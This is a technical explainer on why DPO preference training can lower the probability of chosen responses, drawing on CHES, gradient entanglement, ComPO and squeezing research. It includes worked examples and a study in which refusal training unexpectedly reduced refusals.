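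In the earlier example of "coat" after "A warm" and after "A light", the coefficient is 0.24 between the two positions and 0.08 between the chosen position and itself. If both contexts have the same hidden embedding, of length 1, the difference between these coefficients equals the fall of 0.16 found in that example for full carry-over.

To compute all these coefficients, one needs the model's full distribution at every position. Razin and colleagues simplify by setting every coefficient to one, which leaves a score that needs only the hidden embeddings. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

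CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training.

For example, let H⁺ be (2, 1), so that ‖H⁺‖² = 5. If H⁻ is (1, 1), the score is 3 − 5 = −2. If the rejected response is twice as long with the same average embedding, H⁻ is (2, 2) and the score rises to 6 − 5 = 1. Length has this effect in practice because hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings were positive. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one. A length-normalised version of the score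 uses averages instead of sums.

The score simplifies real training in several ways. It replaces every coefficient with one, but across three models and two datasets, on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive, so the sign is wrong for a large minority. The theory also treats the hidden embedding of every context as a parameter that training can set freely. In a real network, the same layers compute all the embeddings, so a change to one also changes others. Finally, the theorems describe the rate of change at one moment, not the path over a full run.

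The CHES score also can't distinguish between single-token pairs. The model predicts the chosen and rejected tokens from the same hidden embedding, so H⁺ equals H⁻ and the score is always zero. Yet the probabilities of the chosen tokens in the Persona experiments fell by very different amounts. According to the theory, the tokens' unembeddings cause these differences.

### Does the score predict displacement?

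To test the score, Razin and colleagues scored all the pairs in a dataset and picked five subsets of 512 pairs each, around the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They then ran one pass of DPO on each subset separately and recorded how the average log-probability of its chosen responses changed.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the change in their chosen responses' log-probability, which rose in the low-scoring subsets and fell substantially in the high-scoring ones. The researchers reported similar results with OLMo-1B, with IPO in place of DPO, and on the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm.

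They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a cause of displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In nearly all the subsets selected with these measures, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few falls were small. Because the CHES subsets also differ in length, the comparison does not show how well that difference alone would have predicted the changes.

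CHES predicts how much the likelihood of a chosen response will fall, but it doesn't predict which responses will become more likely. The theory has a formula for the change in any other response's likelihood, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and Razin and colleagues found no general rule for them. Researchers therefore have to look at what the trained model generates to tell whether a displacement is benign or catastrophic.

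### Refusal training that made models comply

Refusals are convenient to study because a judge can sort responses to harmful requests into those that refuse and those that comply. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and two models that already refused most of them, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model being trained and labelled them with a judge model. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to rank two responses of the same kind. They then trained each model on its own pairs with one pass of DPO.

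Although this training was meant only to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The log-probability of the chosen refusals also fell, and the trained models complied with some prompts that had originally drawn two refusals.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair raises the probability of one refusal and lowers that of a similar one, much as when "No" is preferred to "Never". Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals also tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. When they instead used human-labelled responses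 from other models, with a refusal always chosen over a non-refusal, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not collapse.

The size of the drop is partly due to the training settings. The researchers used the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, fifty times the rate in their percentile tests and ten times the rate IBM used for its Granite models. A lower rate might have caused less displacement.

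They compared two remedies on these data. The first was to add a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. They tried three strengths for this term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. The second was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when a larger share was kept.

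Filtering kept only 5% of the training pairs, or about 18, since 85% of the benchmark's 435 usable prompts went into training. That is less than one batch of 32, so the filtered run involved much less training than the run on the full dataset. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. The experiment is good evidence that a few pairs with clearly different responses can be more useful than hundreds with similar ones. It is weaker evidence for CHES as a general filter, because a much simpler rule, keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, would have removed most of the same data. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES also helps in ordinary instruction-following.

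### Spillover from other pairs

In a full dataset, training on other pairs also changes the probability of a chosen response. Razin and colleagues work this out for single-token responses. The effect of another pair on the chosen token is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which is almost always positive in practice. The direction of the effect depends on the tokens. For example, the chosen token becomes less likely if it is the rejected response in the other pair.

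A preference pair made up of two other tokens can also lower the chosen token's probability. Suppose the chosen token for one prompt is "No", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "Maybe" 0.05 on that prompt. A second prompt has "Yes" as the chosen token and "Maybe" as the rejected one. Training on the second prompt also raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "Maybe" on the first. "No" then loses log-probability at a rate proportional to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, although the two preferences don't contradict each other.

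Kim and colleagues studied how training on one whole response changes the probability of others. Under their win-rate rule, a gradient step should raise the probability of a chosen response that appears in only one pair, and should not change the probability of a response outside the dataset.

The single training steps described earlier contradicted both predictions. A similar response outside the data gained probability, and many chosen responses lost probability in the joint step. Kim and colleagues attribute these losses partly to correlations in meaning, through which an update for one response also changes others. However, the experiment does not trace each loss to particular similar responses, so it remains unknown how much of the loss is due to meaning.

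The single-pair result is consistent with the Persona experiments. The probability of the chosen response rose after one step on one pair, but most of the chosen tokens in the Persona experiments also rose in probability at first and fell only later, so the first step doesn't show what happens over the next hundred.

Spillover can cause displacement, but it can also make displacement harmless. If paraphrases of the chosen response gain probability, the model may give the preferred answer more often even when the exact wording in the dataset becomes less likely.

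### Using low-margin pairs without the DPO loss

Filtering discards any useful information in the similar pairs. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to keep that information with a method called ComPO. They first set aside low-margin pairs, defined as those whose two responses have log-probabilities that differ by at most 3 under the reference model. They train on the remaining pairs with DPO, then use the low-margin pairs in a different way.

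ComPO makes many small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, 1,600 at each step for Mistral-7B. A change passes only if it makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, so a wider margin is not enough. The method then adds up the changes that passed, subtracts those that failed, and moves the weights a short way in the resulting direction. It uses only the largest entries of that direction, which update about 1% of the output layer, and skips the step if no more than a fifth of the changes passed.

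The authors evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with a baseline response. These are the win rates in percent, adjusted for response length:

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without low-margin pairs | The same, followed by ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
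| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Removing the low-margin pairs made almost no difference. A small margin is a poor sign of similarity, so this is consistent with the results on refusals. Unrelated responses can have the same log-probability, and changing one word in a response can shift its log-probability by more than 3, for example if the model gives the original word a probability of 0.9 and its replacement 0.01. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that CHES might separate the pairs better.

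The ComPO stage raised all four win rates using only 100 low-margin pairs. But on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped from 14.2% to 10.5%. The authors think this may be because its responses had become shorter. In later tests on three newer models, they also sampled unlabelled responses during training and took smaller steps when the model had drifted from its reference. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate from 16.20% to 17.43% on a version of AlpacaEval 2 with a newer judge.

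There is much less evidence that ComPO works by preventing displacement than that it improves win rates. The ComPO paper reports log-probabilities for only one pair in each of two models. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response went from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the intended direction but tiny, and there is no corresponding figure for the whole dataset. ComPO also alters only the output layer, so the hidden embeddings stay unchanged. This alone prevents the chosen token from falling in the way it did in the three-token example, whatever the comparison test contributes. Running ordinary DPO on the output layer alone would help to separate the effect of this restriction from that of the comparison test.

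## Gradient entanglement: why both responses move together

A DPO step adjusts the probabilities of two responses through the same parameters, so the change in each response's log-probability also depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, and they derive a condition for when the two log-probabilities move in the same direction.

### The change in each log-probability

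Write g⁺ for the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) and g⁻ for the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x). A step on one pair changes the parameters by

Δθ = ηβc (g⁺ − g⁻)

If the step is small, any log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ. For the two responses this gives

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ηβc ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ ηβc ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

An SFT step on the chosen response alone would raise its log-probability in proportion to ‖g⁺‖². An SFT step on the rejected response would also raise the chosen response's log-probability, in proportion to ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. DPO reverses the step on the rejected response, so this part of the update lowers the chosen response's log-probability by that amount. Similarly, the step on the chosen response raises the rejected response's log-probability in proportion to ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, which offsets some of the decrease proportional to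 ‖g⁻‖².

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin, ηβc ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖². This is never negative, so in this approximation every step on a pair widens its margin or leaves it unchanged, whether each log-probability rises or falls. Other direct alignment methods have similar formulas with different weights on the two gradients (derived in a later section).

### Apart, both down or both up

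The chosen response gains log-probability as long as ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is at most ‖g⁺‖², and the rejected response loses it as long as ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is at most ‖g⁻‖². There are three possible outcomes. In these invented examples the inner product is always 5, and the changes are in units of ηβc:

| Outcome | ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | 6.5 | 6.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
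| Both down | 4 | 9 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Both up | 9 | 4 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The chosen response can't fall while the rejected one rises, because the margin would then shrink.

"Both down" is likelihood displacement on a single step. Yuan and colleagues consider it most harmful when the chosen responses are worth imitating closely, for example when they come from a stronger model. "Both up" is a problem in safety training, where the aim may be to make a harmful response rare, which a wider margin doesn't guarantee.

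The condition is easier to interpret using the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The chosen response becomes less likely exactly when the cosine is greater than ‖g⁺‖ / ‖g⁻‖. If the gradients have the same length, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, however similar the gradients are, although both changes shrink as the cosine approaches 1.

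When the two gradients point in similar directions, however, a small difference in length is enough to move both responses the same way. Yuan and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.80 to 0.90 between the chosen and rejected gradients when they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of forum-post summaries. At a cosine of 0.85, both responses become less likely if the rejected gradient is more than 1.18 times as long as the chosen one, and both become more likely if the chosen gradient is longer by more than that factor.

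In the April 2025 version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues add that the rejected gradient was often longer than the chosen one, and they give this as the reason both log-probabilities often fall. We would expect a longer rejected gradient when the rejected response has more tokens, since each token adds a term to the gradient, or when its tokens are less probable, since unlikely tokens have larger logit gradients. DPO also makes the rejected tokens less probable during training, which can itself move a pair towards the "both down" case. The CHES score has the same form as the condition, an inner product minus a squared length, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

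On TL;DR, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose and fell together from step to step. By the end of training, both had risen for Mistral and both had fallen for Llama-3. The paper is inconsistent about Mistral, since it also describes DPO as tending to lower both. These averages come from the evaluation set, so they don't test the two formulas, which describe how a training step affects the pair it uses.

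Any small update Δθ, whatever its source, changes the chosen and rejected log-probabilities by ⟨g⁺, Δθ⟩ and ⟨g⁻, Δθ⟩, where g⁺ and g⁻ are their gradients. If the cosine between g⁺ and g⁻ is 0.85, an update in a random direction moves both log-probabilities the same way about 82% of the time. Chosen and rejected responses with similar gradients would therefore tend to move together under almost any kind of training, including SFT.

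### Why shared tokens raise the inner product

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the sum of the inner products between every token gradient in the chosen response and every token gradient in the rejected one. The largest contributions tend to come from the same word in similar contexts. A step that makes "coat" more likely after "A light" will usually make it more likely after "A warm" too, so the gradients for "coat" in those two contexts have a positive inner product. The total grows with the number of such words the two responses share.

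A shared prefix has a different effect from shared words later on. Split each gradient into a part a from the prefix, which is the same for both responses, and the remainder, so that g⁺ = a + b⁺ and g⁻ = a + b⁻. The prefix adds ‖a‖² to the inner product, but it adds the same amount to both squared lengths, and the condition compares these quantities. The change in the chosen response is proportional to

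⟨b⁺, b⁺ − b⁻⟩ + ⟨a, b⁺ − b⁻⟩

and ‖a‖² has dropped out. For example, let b⁺ and b⁻ have squared length 1 and an inner product of −0.5, and let a have squared length 10 and be at right angles to both. Without the prefix the cosine is −0.5, and with it the cosine is 0.86. The chosen response rises by 1.5 in both cases. A high cosine can therefore come from material that has no influence on whether the chosen response falls.

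The remaining prefix term, ⟨a, b⁺ − b⁻⟩, is the effect of the rest of the update on the prefix tokens. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO provides no direct signal to restore prefix tokens the model is unsure of, because their own gradients cancel. These tokens can still lose probability through this indirect effect.

Yuan and colleagues calculate when the chosen response becomes less likely in the case where the two responses differ only in their last token. They assume that only the output layer is trained and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidates for that token. The log-probability of the chosen response's last token then rises by ‖h‖², where h is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts it. If the log-probabilities of the prefix tokens fall by more than ‖h‖² in total, the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely.

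Suppose h has length 1 and each prefix position's hidden embedding has an inner product of 0.5 with h. Suppose also that at each of these positions the model gives the chosen last token a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. Each prefix token then loses 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.005, so 200 of them cancel the gain at the end. In its main text, the paper describes DPO as behaving ideally on pairs that differ only at the end, but in its appendix it concludes that a long prefix makes a violation more likely.

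*GAW-PO* (2026) proposes a remedy based on these token-level inner products. It weakens the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble that of the chosen response.

### One changed token in the middle

Pal and colleagues noticed the problem with shared words before Yuan and colleagues. In *Smaug* (2024), the paper that introduced DPO-Positive, they linked the fall in the chosen response's log-probability to pairs with a small edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes their finding as a possible loss of accuracy on such pairs.

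Yuan and colleagues recount the argument behind this, which concerns two responses of equal length that differ in one token in the middle. At a later position, both contain the same token. Pal and colleagues assume, as described earlier, that the model is at least as sure of this shared token after the chosen word as after the rejected one. Lower certainty produces a larger gradient, so the rejected response's gradient outweighs the chosen one's, and the net push on the shared token is downward.

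The assumption is plausible just after SFT on the chosen responses, because SFT trained the model on the ending only when it follows the chosen word. It will fail for other pairs, such as those where the rejected word is part of a fixed phrase that makes the next word easy to predict.

In Theorem 3, Yuan and colleagues use this argument to derive exact rates for each position, assuming that training adjusts the logits directly. The rates are again in units of ηβc.

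Before the changed token, the log-probabilities stay the same.

At the changed token, the chosen token rises at the rate found in the four-token example:

1 − π(chosen token) + π(rejected token)

As noted earlier, the printed theorem swaps the two probabilities. This doesn't affect the direction of the change, but it can greatly change the size. For a chosen token at 0.90 and a rejected one at 0.05, the correct rate is 0.15, while the printed formula gives 1.85. A chosen token that is already likely cannot become much more likely, so it can offset less of the loss elsewhere in the response.

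After the changed token, let pⱼ be the probability of token j in the chosen response's context and qⱼ its probability in the rejected response's context, and let k be the token that both responses contain. Its log-probability in the chosen response changes by

−(1 − pₖ)(pₖ − qₖ) − Σⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)

Under the assumption, neither part can be positive. If the model gives the shared token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen context and 0.8 in the rejected one, and a single alternative has the rest, the change is −0.01 − 0.01 = −0.02. If the chosen and rejected words in the middle had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the chosen word would rise by 0.7, and it would take 35 such shared tokens to cancel that rise. With the probabilities from the earlier "coat" example, each shared token falls by 0.16, so five are more than enough. Longer shared endings therefore make a net fall more likely.

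This theorem assumes a model with separate logits for the two contexts after the changed token, but its proof combines their gradients as if they acted on the same logits. With separate logits, the ending could not become less likely, as explained earlier. The theorem therefore describes full carry-over from one context to the other, and real models lie somewhere between full carry-over and none.

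The argument also depends on the endings matching token by token. This helps explain why Razin and colleagues found that a small edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback, though they accept that it can cause displacement in controlled settings. Most UltraFeedback pairs consist of separately written responses, which can share many words without sharing an ending.

### The sentiment experiment

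To test the effect of shared tokens, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short texts such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo." The chosen response gives the right label and the rejected response the wrong one. The model went through SFT first and then DPO. The April 2025 version of the paper reports four response formats. The version published at the ICLR conference reports three, with different wording:

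| Format | Chosen response for a positive text | Gradient cosine during training | Chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | positive. | soon negative, and stays so | rises |
| Short suffix | It has a positive sentiment. | positive | falls |
| Long suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | positive, and higher | falls further |

The rejected response is the same sentence with "negative". The results fall in the order Theorem 3 predicts. Comparing the short and long suffixes is more informative than comparing either with the single-token format, because the suffix formats differ only in how much text follows the label, while the single-token format also lacks the opening words "It has a".

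Yuan and colleagues concluded from the token-by-token similarities described earlier that identical words cause entanglement, while contrasting words such as "positive" and "negative" counteract it. That conclusion holds for the identical words after the label. But the words before the label, "It", "has" and "a", have exactly the same gradients in both responses, and they raise the cosine without directly lowering the chosen response's probability.

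The experiment supports the condition itself less strongly. In the April 2025 version, Yuan and colleagues admit that the chosen log-probability fell in cases where the condition was not violated. The ICLR version omits this and presents the results as agreeing with the condition. The cosines it plots lie roughly between −0.2 and 0.4, much lower than on TL;DR. At a cosine of 0.4, the chosen log-probability should fall only if the rejected gradient is at least 2.5 times as long as the chosen one.

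The condition is exact for a sufficiently small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, so the chosen response can't fall there without a violation. Something outside that setting must have caused the fall. Other pairs are one likely source, since every example uses the same sentence. The words after "positive" belong to the chosen response when the text is positive and to the rejected response when it is negative, so training on negative texts pushes down the ending of the chosen response for positive texts. The optimiser and step size may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. It supports the claim that longer shared endings make the chosen response fall further, but not the claim that the condition marks where the fall begins.

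### When a single chosen token rises and when it falls

For responses of one token, Yuan and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees that the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls. But in the Persona experiments described earlier, Razin and colleagues trained on single-token pairs and saw the chosen token's probability fall by up to 0.96. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of trainable parameters.

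Theorem 1 freezes the hidden embedding h and trains only the output layer. It also assumes that SFT has left the model's probability spread evenly over M candidate tokens. Under these assumptions

⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ = −‖h‖² / M and ‖g⁺‖² = ‖g⁻‖² = ‖h‖² (M − 1) / M

so the chosen token gains ‖h‖² and the rejected one loses ‖h‖², whatever M is. The even spread isn't necessary for the chosen token to rise, as the result of Razin and colleagues for trainable unembeddings showed, although without it the inner product may be positive.

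In real training the hidden embedding changes as well, which adds a second part to every gradient. For the chosen token, this part is the token's unembedding minus the average unembedding of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The inner product of the two responses' gradients is the sum of the inner products of both parts. The three-token example from the previous section, with chosen, rejected and other tokens at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, gives these values, where small mismatches come from rounding:

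| What training can change | ‖g⁺‖² | ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ | Change in chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembeddings only, as in Theorem 1 | 1.25 | −0.54 | +1.78 |
| Hidden embedding only | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |
| Both | 1.75 | 0.56 | +1.18 |
| Both, with unembeddings doubled and h halved | 2.31 | 4.27 | −1.95 |

The model gives exactly the same probabilities in all four rows, but the condition fails in the second and fourth. Its failure correctly predicts the falls in those rows because g⁺ and g⁻ can include any parameters, whereas Theorem 1 is restricted to the output layer.

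The rise in GPT-2's single-token format therefore can't be generalised to all one-word answers. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed apart in that model, but gradients for other words or in other models may not.

### From one small step to a training run

All these results describe the first instant of a step. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a study that compares fine-tuning with learning from examples in the prompt, gives the exact remainder for a step of any size. Applied to DPO, it implies that the error in the chosen response's predicted change is at most

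½ κ ‖Δθ‖²

where κ is an upper bound on the curvature of log π(y⁺ | x) along the step. Halving the learning rate halves the predicted change but divides this bound by four. The approximation is therefore good for small steps, with one exception. When ‖g⁺‖² and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ are nearly equal, the predicted change is close to zero and even a small error can reverse its sign.

Over a run, the errors of many steps add up and the gradients change, so we have to recompute their inner product and lengths at each step. A pair may satisfy the condition at the start and violate it fifty steps later. This is consistent with the Persona runs in which the chosen token's probability first rose steeply and then fell part of the way back.

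Yuan and colleagues' condition covers only a pair's effect on itself, but in batch training the other pairs also affect its responses' probabilities. Once the model has learned a pair, c shrinks and so does the pair's effect on itself, so the other pairs increasingly determine how the probability of its chosen response changes.

The choice of optimiser can reverse the prediction. Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale gradients much as RMSprop does. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) explains that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam reduces to normalising each parameter's gradient separately. Adam then behaves much like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to set the direction. In the paper's tests, sign descent fine-tuned models about as well as Adam did.

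An invented model with two parameters shows that the chosen response's log-probability can rise under one optimiser and fall under another. Let g⁺ = (1, 2) and g⁻ = (−2, 3). The inner product is 4 and ‖g⁺‖² is 5, so the condition holds. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻ = (3, −1), which changes the chosen log-probability by 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 = +1. Sign descent moves them along (1, −1), which changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. The margin grows in both cases, by 10 under plain gradient descent and by 4 under sign descent.

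This is one way the probability of a chosen response can fall while the condition holds, even with a single pair and a tiny step. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026), which applies the same first-order calculation to individual tokens, notes that small batches and AdamW also change the actual update. Early in training, one could replace the plain inner product with a version that uses the signs. There may be no such substitute later, since *A Kernel-Based View* cites a proof that no fixed formula of this kind describes Adam in general when batches are large.

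## What pushing down the rejected response does to all other responses

A DPO step changes the probability of every response, including those outside the pair. Most explanations of these side effects start from the negative gradient, the part of the step that pushes down the rejected response. It is easiest to understand on its own.

### A negative step on four tokens

Take the earlier vocabulary of four tokens, with the probabilities A 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.08 and D 0.02, and let training adjust the logits directly. Suppose that D is the rejected token and that there is no chosen token. The step adds the model's distribution minus the one-hot vector of D, so the logits change by +0.6, +0.3, +0.08 and −0.98 per unit step. The average of these changes, weighted by probability, is 0.44. Subtracting it gives the changes in log-probability. The last two columns show the same calculation with A as the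 rejected token:

| Token | Probability | D rejected: change in log-probability | D rejected: change in probability | A rejected: change in log-probability | A rejected: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.16 | +0.098 | −0.26 | −0.154 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.14 | −0.041 | +0.44 | +0.133 |
| C | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.029 | +0.22 | +0.018 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.42 | −0.028 | +0.16 | +0.003 |

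Pushing down D raises the probability of only A, which was already the most likely token. B and C become less likely too, and together they lose more than twice as much probability as D. Pushing down A instead makes all the other tokens more likely.

The difference comes from the other logits. A negative gradient raises each of them in proportion to its token's probability, so when D is the rejected token, A's logit rises most. This increases the sum that the softmax divides by, and any token whose logit rises by less than the average loses probability. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, gives the same explanation.

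For small steps there is an exact rule. Let S be the sum of all the squared probabilities, here 0.457. When a step pushes down token r, the log-probability of any other token i changes by

pᵢ + pᵣ − S

so token i gains only if its probability and the rejected token's add up to more than S. If the rejected token is the most likely one, its probability alone is at least S, and every other token gains.

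### Three factors in every update

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this calculation to networks in which contexts share parameters. They ask how a gradient step in one context x changes the log-probabilities of all tokens in another context x′, and they split the answer into three factors:

Δ log π(· | x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x) + a remainder of order η²

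G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context x. For SFT, it is the model's distribution minus the one-hot vector of the correct token. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits in the two contexts and determines how much training on x changes the logits in x′. A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities in x′. The four-token example used G and A without K because x and x′ were the same context.

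Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" when shown a 9, because it processes the two images similarly. Its predictions for images that look very different from the 4 barely change.

For a longer response, the effects of all its positions add up. DPO has two such sums, one for the chosen response and one with the opposite sign for the rejected response. G has the factor βc in both. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of the carry-over stay fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland tested this assumption on the digit network and on language models.

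### The squeezing effect

The example in which D was the rejected token shows what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect, where a negative gradient moves probability to the token that was already most likely. They prove that, for a single context in which the hidden embedding is fixed and only the output layer changes, a step of any size lowers the rejected token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. This happens because the rejected token's logit falls relative to all the others, and no other logit rises by more than that of the most likely remaining token.

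The proof guarantees that the favourite gains but not how much. With a uniform distribution, all the other tokens gain equally. For less even distributions, Ren and Sutherland describe three trends, which they do not present as theorems:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more peaked the distribution, the fewer tokens gain.
- The less likely the rejected token, the more the other tokens lose and the more the favourite gains.

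The last part of the third trend does not hold in the four-token example. Pushing down B, which has a probability of 0.3, raises A's probability by 0.27, whereas pushing down D raises it by only 0.10. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B when B is rejected, but when D is rejected, about 70% of the gain comes from B and C, neither of which was rejected.

The second trend also needs a qualification, because the log-probabilities of many responses can fall steeply while very little probability moves. If the favourite has a probability of 0.99, pushing down a very unlikely token lowers the log-probability of every other unlikely token by almost 1 per unit step, but raises the favourite's probability by only 0.01.

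Ren and Sutherland also simulated single large steps in a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, a negative gradient on one class spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

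In DPO, pushing up the chosen response can cancel this effect at the first position where the two responses differ, because they have the same context there. If the judge prefers B over D in the four-token example, B gains 0.72 in log-probability, D loses 1.28, and A and C each lose 0.28, so the favourite no longer gains. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and credit Razin and colleagues for pointing it out.

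Squeezing can therefore arise only after the responses have diverged. From then on, the negative gradient can concentrate probability on the tokens that were already most likely in the rejected response's contexts. The chosen response has different contexts, so its tokens become less likely only if the effect carries over through K to those contexts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. But less of the effect carries over between dissimilar contexts, so only experiments can show how strongly squeezing affects the chosen response.

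### What the trained models did

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on 5,000 random pairs from either the Helpful and Harmless dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of these pairs, they tracked the log-probabilities of both responses and of others, such as rephrasings of each, responses to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words.

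During SFT, the probability of the chosen responses rose steadily, while that of many similar responses rose and then fell. During DPO, all the tracked responses became less likely, although the appendix notes that the chosen ones first became briefly more likely. Consistent with the idea of carry-over, the probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings, which in turn fell faster than that of the chosen response's rephrasings.

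Ren and Sutherland then looked for the responses that had gained probability. At each position in a chosen response, they took the model's most likely next token given the response's actual text up to that point, and summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. This sum, which they describe as the log-probability of the greedy response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT.

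The rise shows that the model's predictions became much more peaked, as expected from squeezing. It is weaker evidence that the negative gradient was the cause. The most likely tokens are identified again at each measurement, so the sum can rise even if the tokens that were originally most likely lose probability. When the most likely token is also the one in the chosen response, the half of the update that pushes up the chosen response raises the sum too. Training on the negative gradient alone would separate its effect from that of the chosen half.

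Experiments with longer SFT also support this explanation. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the chosen responses for ten epochs before DPO, instead of one or none, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO. They explain that longer SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, both of which should strengthen squeezing.

They also suggest that squeezing could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. This would fit Rafailov and colleagues' baseline with a constant c, which ended its summaries by repeating "when".

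### Training on the rejected responses first

If squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this counterintuitive idea on Qwen1.5-1.8B. They gave one copy of the model two epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, and another copy two epochs on both the chosen and the rejected ones. Both copies then went through the same DPO training. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared their answers, and the second copy won this share of the comparisons:

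| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training on rejected responses was a slight disadvantage before DPO but an advantage afterwards, and the greedy response's log-probability rose more slowly. However, the two judges disagree about the size of the benefit, and the second copy had also seen twice as many responses during SFT. A control with the same amount of additional SFT on other good responses would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra SFT alone.

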